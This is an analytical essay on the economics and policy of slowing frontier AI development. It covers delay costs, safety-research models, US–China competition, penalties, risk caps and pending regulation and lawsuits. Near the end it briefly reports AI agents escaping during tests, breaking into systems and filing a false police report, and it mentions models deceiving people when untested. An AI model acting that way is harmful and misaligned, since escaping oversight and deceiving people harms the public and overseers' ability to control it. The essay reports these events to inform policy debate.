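The usual practice of discounting gives almost no weight to people in the distant future. Few people would defend valuing one life today above 8 billion lives in 500 years, but a 5% discount rate implies this, as Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, points out in a lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (2026).

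Lowering the discount rate can raise or lower the acceptable risk in Jones's model. With γ at 2, infinite consumption and no improvement in health, it cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more of the future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. That calculation keeps the birth rate the same, so fewer deaths make the population permanently larger, and future people gain enormously if the gamble succeeds.

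The 91% figure is a poor guide to policy, because a planner could wait for a safer AI and still give nearly all of those future people the same long lives. Giving them more weight is a good reason to take risk seriously, but it doesn't by itself favour gambling now.

Governments can justify a lot of safety spending without settling any of this. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They think the argument from future generations goes too far for a democracy, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now. But giving future generations even a modest weight can matter. If they count for twice as much as everyone alive today, preventing extinction is worth three times what it would be if only people alive today counted, and spending 1% of GDP on it passes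 the cost-benefit test even on Jones's assumptions.

### Who agreed to the risk?

People often accept deadly risks, but a miner, for example, can ask for higher pay or leave. Nobody can opt out of an extinction risk, and Leigh notes that future people cannot vote, bargain or sue.

The average gain also doesn't show who benefits. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, nearly all of the gain goes to owners of capital. A worker with no investments has m close to 1, so unless the owners share their gains or AI improves her health, the largest risk she should accept is close to zero. An office worker whose pay falls would bear the risk and lose income as well. People in countries that gain nothing from the American boom would face the same risk of catastrophe.

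No single level of risk would suit everyone, even if AI made everyone richer by the same percentage. If γ is 2 and AI makes everyone ten times richer, someone who consumes half the US average should accept a risk of up to 26%. Someone who consumes twice the average should accept no more than 6.5%, because she already has most of the benefit that money can bring her.

The people deciding how much catastrophic risk to accept are not representative of humanity. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and chief executives to decide, and think these leaders' careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. Competition may also push them to take risks they would rather avoid.

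Unanimous consent is too strict a rule, though, because it would also forbid slowing down. Someone with a disease that faster AI might cure hasn't agreed to wait. Elected governments often make choices like this for people who disagree, and they have a better claim to do so than a company's board. But extinction would be permanent, whereas a government that slowed AI too much could change its policy the following year, though too late for some patients.

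## What would a delay cost, and what would it buy?

Most proposals for slowing AI would delay stronger models without ending AI development, so governments usually have to choose between a faster and a slower pace. At a slower pace, people go without the extra income that stronger models would bring, and some may die whom those models could have saved. But researchers get more time to make the models safe.

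### The output lost in a year

If AI's yearly benefit eventually levels off, delaying development by a year costs one year of benefit at that level. Developing AI at half speed for two years costs as much in the end as stopping for one.

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030 give a rough idea of what a delay would cost the United States. The table shows the extra GDP in each scenario, minus the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. It includes only the part that needs better models than those of mid-2026, because slowing the frontier would not delay the rest. For the modest scenario, this assumes that old models save as much time per use as new ones.

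| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain by 2030 | $0.4 trillion | $2.0 trillion | $7.6 trillion |
| Share that needs better models | 30% | 64% | 84% |
| Cost of getting those models a year late | $0.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $6.4 trillion |
| Cost per American | about $350 | about $3,700 | about $19,000 |

If AI leads to explosive growth, the benefit doesn't level off and the cost of a delay is larger. With growth of 30% a year, a one-year delay leaves output 23% lower in every later year than it would have been. Incomes would still grow just as fast, but they would reach each level a year later.

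These costs are large, but a small reduction in the risk of extinction would justify them. At $10 million a life, a year's delay is worth its cost if it lowers the risk by about 0.04 percentage points in the substantial scenario or 0.19 points in the extreme one. With Chevalier's much lower value of $750,000 per life, the delay would have to lower the risk by 0.5 or 2.5 points.

### What existing models could still add

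The shares in the table are probably too high, because existing models can do more than people used them for in late 2025. An insurer that needs two years to reorganise its claims department can begin with today's models and switch to better ones later, so it may lose much less than a year of benefits if frontier development is delayed by a year.

Some wider use depends on better models, though. An insurer that has to check everything an agent does may not use it at all, so a more reliable model would bring in new customers as well as help existing ones.

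A pause could also make existing models cheaper. The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) is to make companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A company that had been using 45% of its chips for customers could then serve more than twice as many requests. It might also buy fewer chips, since it could no longer use them to build better models.

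### Pausing electricity in 1880

Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies. He expects AI to do so much work and research that it will eventually drive nearly all economic growth, so stopping it would then be much like stopping technology altogether.

This is a good argument against a permanent ban. If people had been stuck with the generators of 1880, electricity would have remained a curiosity in most places. But if everything electrical had arrived one year later, Americans today would have roughly last year's income, which is about 2% less. Even 2% may be too high an estimate, because electricity spread slowly. Electric motors didn't supply half the mechanical power in American factories until about 1920, so a slightly later start might have made little difference to many factories.

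Barnett also points out that limiting the supply of chips would slow robot development, because developers train robots partly in computer simulations. This is a reason to limit frontier model training directly and leave other uses of chips alone.

Barnett's argument goes beyond economics. Farming destroyed the world hunter-gatherers knew, sometimes violently, but humanity went on. He thinks AI may likewise end the world we know while creating new minds whose lives also matter. He expects them to live peacefully with people and would consider it a terrible tragedy if they didn't.

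Someone who hopes AI minds will have good lives can still support a delay. Those lives could start a year later, and the extra year may make a peaceful outcome more likely.

### Lives lost while waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a stronger case for hurrying in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill them and reverse ageing. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who can have a potentially fatal operation now, or wait for a better surgeon and risk dying in the meantime.

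Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At a 20-year-old's death rate, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%. This is only the break-even point for average lifespan, and Bostrom doesn't recommend a policy based on it.

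Waiting can make the launch safer. The table, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows how long to wait once the technology is ready, if the only aim is to maximise the life expectancy of people alive today.

| Safety research cuts the risk each year by | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
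| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when the risk is high and falls at a moderate rate. If the risk falls very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting achieves little.

The rule behind these numbers is to keep waiting as long as

yearly fall in risk > d × (1 − P) − 1 ÷ 1,400,

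where P is the current chance of catastrophe and d is the share of people who die each year without superintelligence. Bostrom sets d at 1 ÷ 40 = 2.5%, which fits a life expectancy of 40 years if people are equally likely to die at any age. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or only 0.75% of the world's population. The model therefore counts more than three times too many deaths in a short delay.

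With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the table gives a wait of eight months. Putting the actual death rate into the same formula gives about 11 years, or somewhat less if we allow for today's population getting older.

At the actual death rate, delaying AI by a year would save more lives than it lost if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points, even if AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. If AI would at first prevent only a tenth of deaths, because drugs need trials and hospitals need time to change, the threshold is about 0.075 points.

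Adding the lost income in the extreme scenario brings the higher threshold to about one percentage point. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk of catastrophe at 5%. Someone who accepts that figure should support a year's delay if it would remove a fifth of that risk, or one percentage point.

Bostrom considers only people alive today. People who also care about future generations lose less by waiting, because most future lives can begin later. For them, the main drawback of waiting is that something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs that background danger against the progress of safety research. Ord's estimates imply a background danger of roughly 0.1 percentage points a year, so to be worthwhile, a year's delay would have to lower the risk from AI by only slightly more than that.

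Bostrom raises two points that favour speed. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from gambling on AI and less time to wait, so giving them extra weight makes the best delay shorter. A pause can also backfire. For example, if it comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse a later pause that would do more good.

Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should slow down far more than it has, calls Bostrom's position in *full speed ahead* accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But in many of Bostrom's examples, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. That plan requires a company to hold back an enormously valuable product just when competition makes doing so hardest.

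### Could the United States lose its lead?

A delay could cost far more than a year of benefits if it let China take over the industry for good. Estimates of the American lead are fairly close. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put it at about six months. He also warned against sacrificing safety to stay ahead. Dan Wang puts the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and the AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight.

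We can't tell from these figures what would happen if American companies slowed down. Part of China's progress comes from the United States, especially through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*). If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US agencies have accused six of these companies of distillation, but analysts think Chinese companies have also become more efficient.

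The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped development completely. China would be covering four to eight months of American progress in 12 months, which is between a third and two-thirds of the American pace. So the United States could perhaps slow to a little over half its present speed for some time without losing much of its lead. It probably couldn't go much slower, because Chinese companies could still copy whatever American companies built.

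The United States also has far more computing power. Wang puts its advantage at about seven to one, and Parrack (2026) puts it at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest.

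Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart and can therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast. It could match the Chinese company's speed with less than a third of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. But if three or four such Chinese companies pooled their chips, most of that advantage would disappear.

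Parrack also argues that pacing might not slow a company down overall, because accidents and failed training runs have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. That is plausible for a mild slowdown. A company that works at 80% of full speed for a year loses about two and a half months, and avoiding accidents might save that much. But it is very unlikely to save enough time to make up for working at half speed.

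The United States' lead is also worth less if someone can steal its companies' models. Parrack and the AI Futures Project doubt that those companies could stop a foreign government from doing so, so time spent on security could leave the country further ahead.

Even if China took the lead in AI, Americans could probably still get much of the productivity gain by using Chinese models. They would lose profits and, more importantly, military and political power. Those losses are serious reasons to protect the lead, but they are separate from the value of automating work.

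### A model of buying safety with time

A delay makes AI safer only if people use the time well. Gan works out how much safety a year could buy with a model of the period after AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, it takes 18 months from there to AI that beats top experts at nearly every mental task. An AI company, or lab, divides its computing power between three uses:

- 45% serves customers.
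- 50% goes to research that makes models more capable.
- 5% goes to safety research.

The danger in any month is

(danger from having the model + danger per advance × speed of advance) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. A model can cause a disaster in any month that it is running, so this danger grows the longer a lab keeps it. Training a stronger model brings a separate danger, because nobody yet knows how it will behave. This depends on how far the lab advances and is the same in total whether it takes one year or two.

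Slowing down without learning anything can make things worse, because a risky model is kept for longer. If a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each month, the risk is about 6% over six months and 11% over twelve. In one of Gan's examples, limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the total risk by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing.

*Existential Risk and Growth*, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, distinguishes two kinds of danger. If most of the danger comes from living with a risky technology, moving quickly to a safer one can lower the total. If most of it comes from each new advance, speed makes no difference to the total unless haste makes the advances themselves more dangerous. Speed can also help by making people richer and more willing to pay for safety. For frontier AI, the argument for speed works only if the stronger models that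 development eventually produces are safer than today's.

In Gan's model, a delay is worthwhile because of the safety knowledge gained during it. When safety research gets its usual 5% of the lab's computing power, a month of it removes 8.3% of all later danger. Giving it all the computing power, 20 times as much, makes the research only about 2.7 times faster, because researchers run the most useful experiments first.

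A lab that starts late can also recover some of the lost time. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after a year the lab has four times as much. It can then follow its original schedule, one year late, using 12.5% of its computing power for capability research instead of 50%. If it used 50% again, Gan's equations imply that it would finish only about five months late.

A lab can catch up rapidly after a delay only if it keeps buying chips while it waits, which it may not do if it can't use them to build better models. Catching up rapidly could also cancel some of the benefit of waiting if haste makes each advance more dangerous.

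### What the time buys in Gan's model

Gan looks for policies that keep the monthly danger below a fixed limit and never put the lab more than 12 months behind its original schedule. Under the most cautious policy, the lab spends the first year entirely on safety research. It then develops its models on the original schedule, using 12.5% of its computing power for capabilities and the rest for safety.

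| Policy | How well safety research works | Risk of catastrophe | Services lost in two years | Services lost in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | as estimated | 75% | none | none |
| Cautious policy | 69% as well as estimated | 8% | all | 13% |
| Cautious policy | as estimated | 2% | all | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then a mixture | as estimated | 8% | about half | 4.1% |

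The 13% loss over five years greatly understates the cost, because customers would get nothing for two and a half years. The loss is small only because Gan expects AI services to be much more valuable by the end of the five years. A real company would struggle to pay for its chips without customers, so the last policy is more realistic.

If safety research is less than 57% as productive as estimated, no policy can meet both limits. The danger from the final model must fall to about 1/57 of its original level, which takes 5.8 halvings. If the lab uses all its computing power for safety, each halving takes an estimated 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes about 17 months. At half the estimated productivity, it would take about 34 months, and the lab has only 30.

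These results depend on the judgements of one group, the AI Futures Project, which supplied the 75% risk, the 18 months, the year of delay and the estimate that good regulation could cut the risk to 40%. Gan used that last estimate to work out how productive safety research is. The group offered the 75% and the 40% "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how hard the problem is.

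Someone who expects less danger can still use the model. If the full-speed risk were 5% instead of 75%, the cautious policy would cut it to about 0.3%, a reduction of nearly five percentage points instead of 67. That is still several times the reduction needed to justify a year's delay.

The best time to pause is less certain. In the basic version of Gan's model, an immediate 12-month pause with more safety research cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, and starting the pause later leaves the risk higher. But suppose stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn from early models is useless for later ones. The best pause then starts after nine months and cuts the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. So Bostrom's advice to pause late could be right, but in this example waiting lowers the risk by only three percentage points, and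 a lab that waited too long might lose the chance to pause.

### Can society learn about the harm without taking the risk?

Gan's labs learn mostly through research. Society may also learn by using AI, and economists disagree about whether that favours caution. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman model a technology that might be very harmful, with people learning over time whether it is. If industries can't easily stop using the technology after adopting it, the best policy in their model is to adopt it gradually, starting where a failure would do the least damage. For example, a hospital might use AI agents for billing long before it uses them in operating theatres.

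One surprising result is that faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption if the possible harm grows with the technology's productivity, because there is more to lose by adopting it too early.

Gans reaches a different conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), because he assumes that people learn about harm mainly by using AI. Suppose a fault in a bookkeeping agent hits one user in 10,000 each year. With 1,000 users, the first case would take ten years on average to appear, but with 100,000 users, about ten cases would appear in the first year, and the developer could fix the fault. If people can also stop using the product when it goes wrong, adopting it quickly may be safer in the long run.

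Gans's argument applies to frequent mistakes that people can repair, such as errors in tax returns, but not to an irreversible catastrophe, which people would learn about too late. The argument also supports wider use of existing models, which a government could allow while slowing the development of stronger ones.

### A year or two, or many years?

Amodei expects a great deal from an extra year or two of alignment research. He adds in his second essay that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project that making them very small would take many years. Lifland doesn't think researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even if AI speeds up their work.

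The disagreement may partly be about how dangerous AI is to begin with. The table extends the formula Gan used to estimate the productivity of safety research. In it, the lab pauses at the start and keeps safety research at its usual 5% share.

| Extra time for safety research | Risk if it starts at 75% | Risk if it starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 10% |
| 1 year | 40% | 3.8% |
| 2 years | 18% | 1.5% |
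| 3 years | 8.5% | 0.7% |
| 5 years | 3.4% | 0.3% |

A two-year delay greatly reduces the risk in both columns, as Amodei expects. But someone who starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe would still face an 18% chance after two years, and could reasonably want many more. If safety research were half as productive, the same reductions would take about twice as long. Progress may also slow once researchers have solved the easier problems, in which case the later years would reduce the risk by less than the table suggests.

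The measures Amodei has proposed would delay AI progress by much less than a year. Lifland estimates that the 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay such AI by about four weeks if the company maintained the wait throughout. Its six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days because the rest of its research continues. Lifland thinks this last estimate is slightly too low.

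Amodei would let a government agency make the waiting period much longer. But if the AI Futures Project is right about China, the United States has only about a year to spare if it delays alone. Lifland therefore wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while their government tries to reach an agreement with China. If that failed, they would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states would build the technology first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

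Better evidence on how much safety research achieves could narrow the gap between them. Gan's estimate implies that a year of this research removes nearly two-thirds of the danger. If, after a year's work, new models that don't know they're being tested are just as likely to deceive people or break into other systems, a delay of a year or two won't be enough. If such behaviour falls by two-thirds or more even as the models get stronger, Amodei's hope will look much more realistic.

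## Could binding rules succeed where voluntary restraint fails?

Under competition, companies break promises to slow down when doing so is profitable. A law can make it unprofitable, so the weakness of voluntary restraint doesn't show that binding rules would fail too. Binding rules could still fail if a government can't detect violations, sets penalties too low or has no way to deal with foreign competitors.

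### A penalty for going fast

In the earlier example of two racing companies, going fast makes a company $35 billion better off whatever its rival does. Suppose a government charges each company $40 billion for going fast. In billions of dollars, the results become:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 50 | 50 |
| A fast, B slow | 45 | 5 |
| Both fast | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a company that goes fast must pay a $40 billion penalty. If B goes slow, A makes $50 billion by going slow and $45 billion by going fast. If B goes fast, A makes $5 billion by going slow and nothing by going fast. A therefore does best by going slow whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Any penalty above $35 billion has this effect if it is certain to be imposed. Both companies then go slow, so neither pays the penalty, and each expects to make $50 billion instead of the $40 billion it would have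 made in the race.

The penalty has to be larger if companies might escape it. If the government catches half of all violations, the fine must exceed $70 billion, and if it catches a quarter, $140 billion. Few companies could pay that much, so bigger fines can't fully make up for poor detection. But a government can also order a company to stop training a model, which works even if the company has no money left.

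### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. In the two-company example, going fast adds five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and a company would slow down only if this raised its expected liability by at least $35 billion. It would therefore have to be able to pay outsiders at least $700 billion. Hardly any company could pay that after a catastrophe that had also wrecked its own business.

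A government could require developers to buy insurance. An insurer charges for the risk before anything goes wrong and has a reason to inspect its customers' precautions. However, the $20 billion of cover discussed in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* would cost a fast company only about $1 billion, or 5% of the cover. Compulsory insurance could make companies more careful about accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but it wouldn't end this race.

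Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. He argues that AI companies should pay for harm they cause through carelessness, and that obeying a safety law shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz quotes these passages and agrees with them.

### Four ways to limit development

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to limit development directly, with example figures:

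- **A pause.** Companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The government could order this with almost no preparation, as a stopgap.
- **Minimum computing shares.** Companies use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.
- **A lag.** Companies may use AI in their AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
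- **A risk cap.** Independent assessors estimate the chance that each company will cause an existential catastrophe, and the company must keep it below 1% a month.

If a rule required companies to devote a minimum share of their chips to safety research, auditors could count the chips. But they couldn't easily tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and much work does both. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share to build better models would then be paying for work its competitors could use. The requirement could also make the safety research less useful, because companies wouldn't want to run it on secret production code.

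A fixed share also slows research less as companies buy more chips. Suppose a company used half its computing power to improve its models before the rule, and the safety work helps capabilities as much as another 5% would. The effective share then falls from 50% to 10%. If speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, research slows to a little under half its former speed. But if the company's chips double every six months, research returns to its former speed after about 14 months. The government would have to keep lowering the share or limit the number of chips.

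The lag affects companies most when AI is improving quickly, because a nine-month-old model is then much worse than the newest one. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development therefore have less reason to object to the lag. Companies would probably also release new models to the public before using them in their own research, giving outsiders time to find faults. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

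A risk cap gives companies more freedom. They could meet it by withdrawing a model that misbehaves, or by switching to a safer design that needs ten times as much computing power. The AI Futures Project calls its example cap of 1% a month "enormously high", and chose it for a scenario in which full-speed development carries a 75% risk. Three companies each at that limit would together run about a 30% risk of catastrophe in a year. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

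### What each rule leaves uncertain

Each rule controls one thing and lets others vary. The table also includes an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much AI may advance in each period and changes as evidence comes in.

| Rule | What it fixes | What remains uncertain | What someone must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability with insurance | Who pays for harm | Speed and risk | Who caused the harm, and how much |
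| Risk cap | The estimated monthly risk | How long development takes | The risk itself |
| Minimum computing shares | How much computing power goes to each use | The remaining risk | What companies use their chips for |
| Lag | The age of models used in AI research | Speed and risk | Which models do AI research |
| Adaptive speed limit | The largest advance allowed in each period | Whether companies go slower than the limit | How advanced the technology is, and new evidence of danger |

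Gan shows how much can depend on the choice between a risk cap and minimum shares. If safety research turned out half as productive as estimated, a risk cap designed to delay development by 12 months would delay it by 25. At a quarter of the estimate, it would delay it by 52. Minimum shares would keep the delay at 12 months but leave more risk.

Gan also tested the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Minimum shares lowered the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. The effect of a risk cap ranged from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase, and the effect of a lag ranged from a 36-point reduction to a 12-point increase. The cap and the lag mainly slow companies late in development, when their models are most dangerous. This delay helps if researchers learn a lot from advanced models, but otherwise it only means that companies run dangerous models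 for longer.

This result favours minimum shares if nobody knows how productive safety research is. In August, however, the AI Futures Project counted late slowing as an advantage because advanced models could help with the safety work.

### The adaptive speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, offer a mathematical case for limiting how fast a technology is scaled up. They model a company that bears less of the harm than society does, or collects more of the gains, and may know things the regulator doesn't. In the model, people learn about the danger both by scaling the technology up and by waiting, but scaling up is irreversible and waiting delays the benefits.

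The regulator works out how fast it would develop the technology itself, using only what it knows, and forbids the company to go faster, though the company can always go slower. For example, the regulator might let the largest training run double each year. The company would then double its largest run if its private tests looked safe, but might choose to grow it by only 20% if they looked alarming.

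Since the company gives the harm less weight than society does, any news that makes it slow down should worry society at least as much. The company's private knowledge can therefore make the expected result better than under the regulator's plan, but not worse. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule guarantees a better result in the worst case of what the company might know or want. If the number of technology levels is finite, this is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator never has a reason to replace later. That matters because a company may not prepare for a limit it expects the government to drop.

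Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), favoured a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota. The newer model adds learning by waiting, so the timing of each advance matters as well as the total.

The guarantee doesn't protect against mistakes by the regulator, which will set the limit too high if it badly underestimates the danger. The model also contains only one company and no foreign rival, so it supports speed limits in general, but a government can't use it to work out how fast is safe when another country is racing.

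### Amodei's five principles

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for a US law. Lifland quotes most of the details:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic already does.
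4. A company waits, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The government paces the frontier, for instance by blocking models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The first three principles mainly give the government the information it would need to enforce the other two. The fourth is a shorter version of the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag. Amodei would let the government block commercial releases as well as training and internal use, where the summer's accidents happened. He wants a clear procedure for such decisions and would let states pass stricter laws in most areas.

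Lifland supports the first three principles and thinks the waiting period should be longer. He disagrees with the fifth and prefers a limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research. In August his group called a risk cap its best guess at the ideal system, but said it needed preparation. By December the group was arguing that this kind of regulation was wrong for now.

### If the work continues abroad

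A US law can't bind Chinese developers, so it might only change who builds the most dangerous models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect in a scenario where a second country is six months behind and keeps racing.

| Rule in the leading country | Global risk of catastrophe | Part that comes from the second country | Global risk if the second country's danger continues after the leader finishes |
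|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| Risk cap | 97% | 47 points | 99% |
| Lag | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| 5% for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10 points | 94% |

If the leading country had no rival, a risk cap would lower its own risk from 75% to 65%. With a rival, the cap slows the leader near the end and gives the second country time to catch up by building equally dangerous models. Minimum shares spread the delay more evenly and do much better.

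The first two columns of percentages apply only if danger from both countries ends as soon as one finishes, for example because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone. If the danger continues, every rule leaves a risk of at least 86%, as the last column shows. These percentages come from a scenario with very high risk, but they show how much the case for acting alone depends on whether the winner could end the danger.

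### How long an agreement could last

An agreement between the two countries would remove this problem if each could catch the other cheating in time. Suppose each country values a mutual pause at 2.5, a race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If inspectors catch one country cheating in time, the other resumes development and both are back in a race. Cheating has a lower expected value than pausing once the chance of detection exceeds (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%.

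That is a modest requirement, but it gets harder to meet because both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause. At the start, a secret programme in the second country would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Inspectors then have less time to find it, so they need to spend more on looking. Eventually inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries.

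| Change to the basic example | Month in which the agreement stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The second country has as much computing power as the leader | It never starts |

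Gan chose the values and monitoring costs for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. When Gan puts the scenario's own very high risks into the model, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the second country knows that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, because a race would be too deadly.

A treaty for a long pause needs terms that keep working as chips accumulate. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" includes a pause from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as the basic example allows. Limiting new chips and making inspections cheaper should both help.

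Under Plan A, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and all large training would take place in audited centres. The main gap would be undeclared chips. Devices that monitor a data centre's network traffic could help inspectors check how declared chips are being used, but governments would first have to develop and install these devices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reviews such methods and finds that using them would take substantial political will, though good verification could make governments more willing to sign an agreement.

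Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The planned hotline between the United States and China is a much smaller step that could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI agents for a deliberate attack. But a country secretly breaking an agreement won't report itself, so the hotline can't replace inspections.

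### What binds companies now

The European Union has the strongest powers in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which cover transparency and reducing risk. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their sale, The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

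At Anthropic's recent rate of $46 billion a year in revenue, the largest fine would be about $1.4 billion. That is about 4% of the $35 billion in the example of two companies, which is itself a made-up figure. Losing the European market would hurt far more. Neither penalty limits how fast a company that follows the rules can improve its models.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies over the summer's break-ins. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. So far the Commission has only sent the companies questions, including whether the attacks affected organisations in the EU, and is assessing their replies.

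The investigations may fail because the agents escaped during tests, and the Act exempts research. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such tests. Stanciuc's account suggests that the Commission could still treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks. If the exemption does apply, the EU's main AI law would not cover the stage at which the worst known accidents happened.

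In the United States, Congress hasn't regulated frontier AI, and the White House Accord is voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Federal law could change soon. Democrats won back control of Congress in November and have stressed the need for regulation, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

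Swenson's article describes an attempt by four nonprofits to get a limit from a court instead. On 12 November they asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices. The complaint lists attacks by AI agents, including an attempt to break into a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

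Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want the court to treat recursive self-improvement, among other practices, as unlawful. No defendant had responded by 13 November, and no court had ruled.

An order against all five companies would remove much of their fear of losing ground to an American rival. But a judge would have to turn a general business law into a detailed limit on AI research, and would have no power over Chinese developers. The case seems more likely to uncover internal documents or push Congress to act than to stop frontier development by itself.

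### Objections to binding rules

Large companies can turn safety rules to their advantage. If audits cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend half. Karpf points out that Amodei's plan comes from the company now winning the race. A limit could make it harder for others to catch up.

A government can avoid much of the first problem by applying the rules only to companies with enough computing power to build frontier models. The second is harder to remove, because some rivals trying to overtake Anthropic are above any sensible threshold. That is a better reason for elected governments to write the limits and pair them with competition law than for having no limits, since the race already favours companies that can afford the largest data centres.

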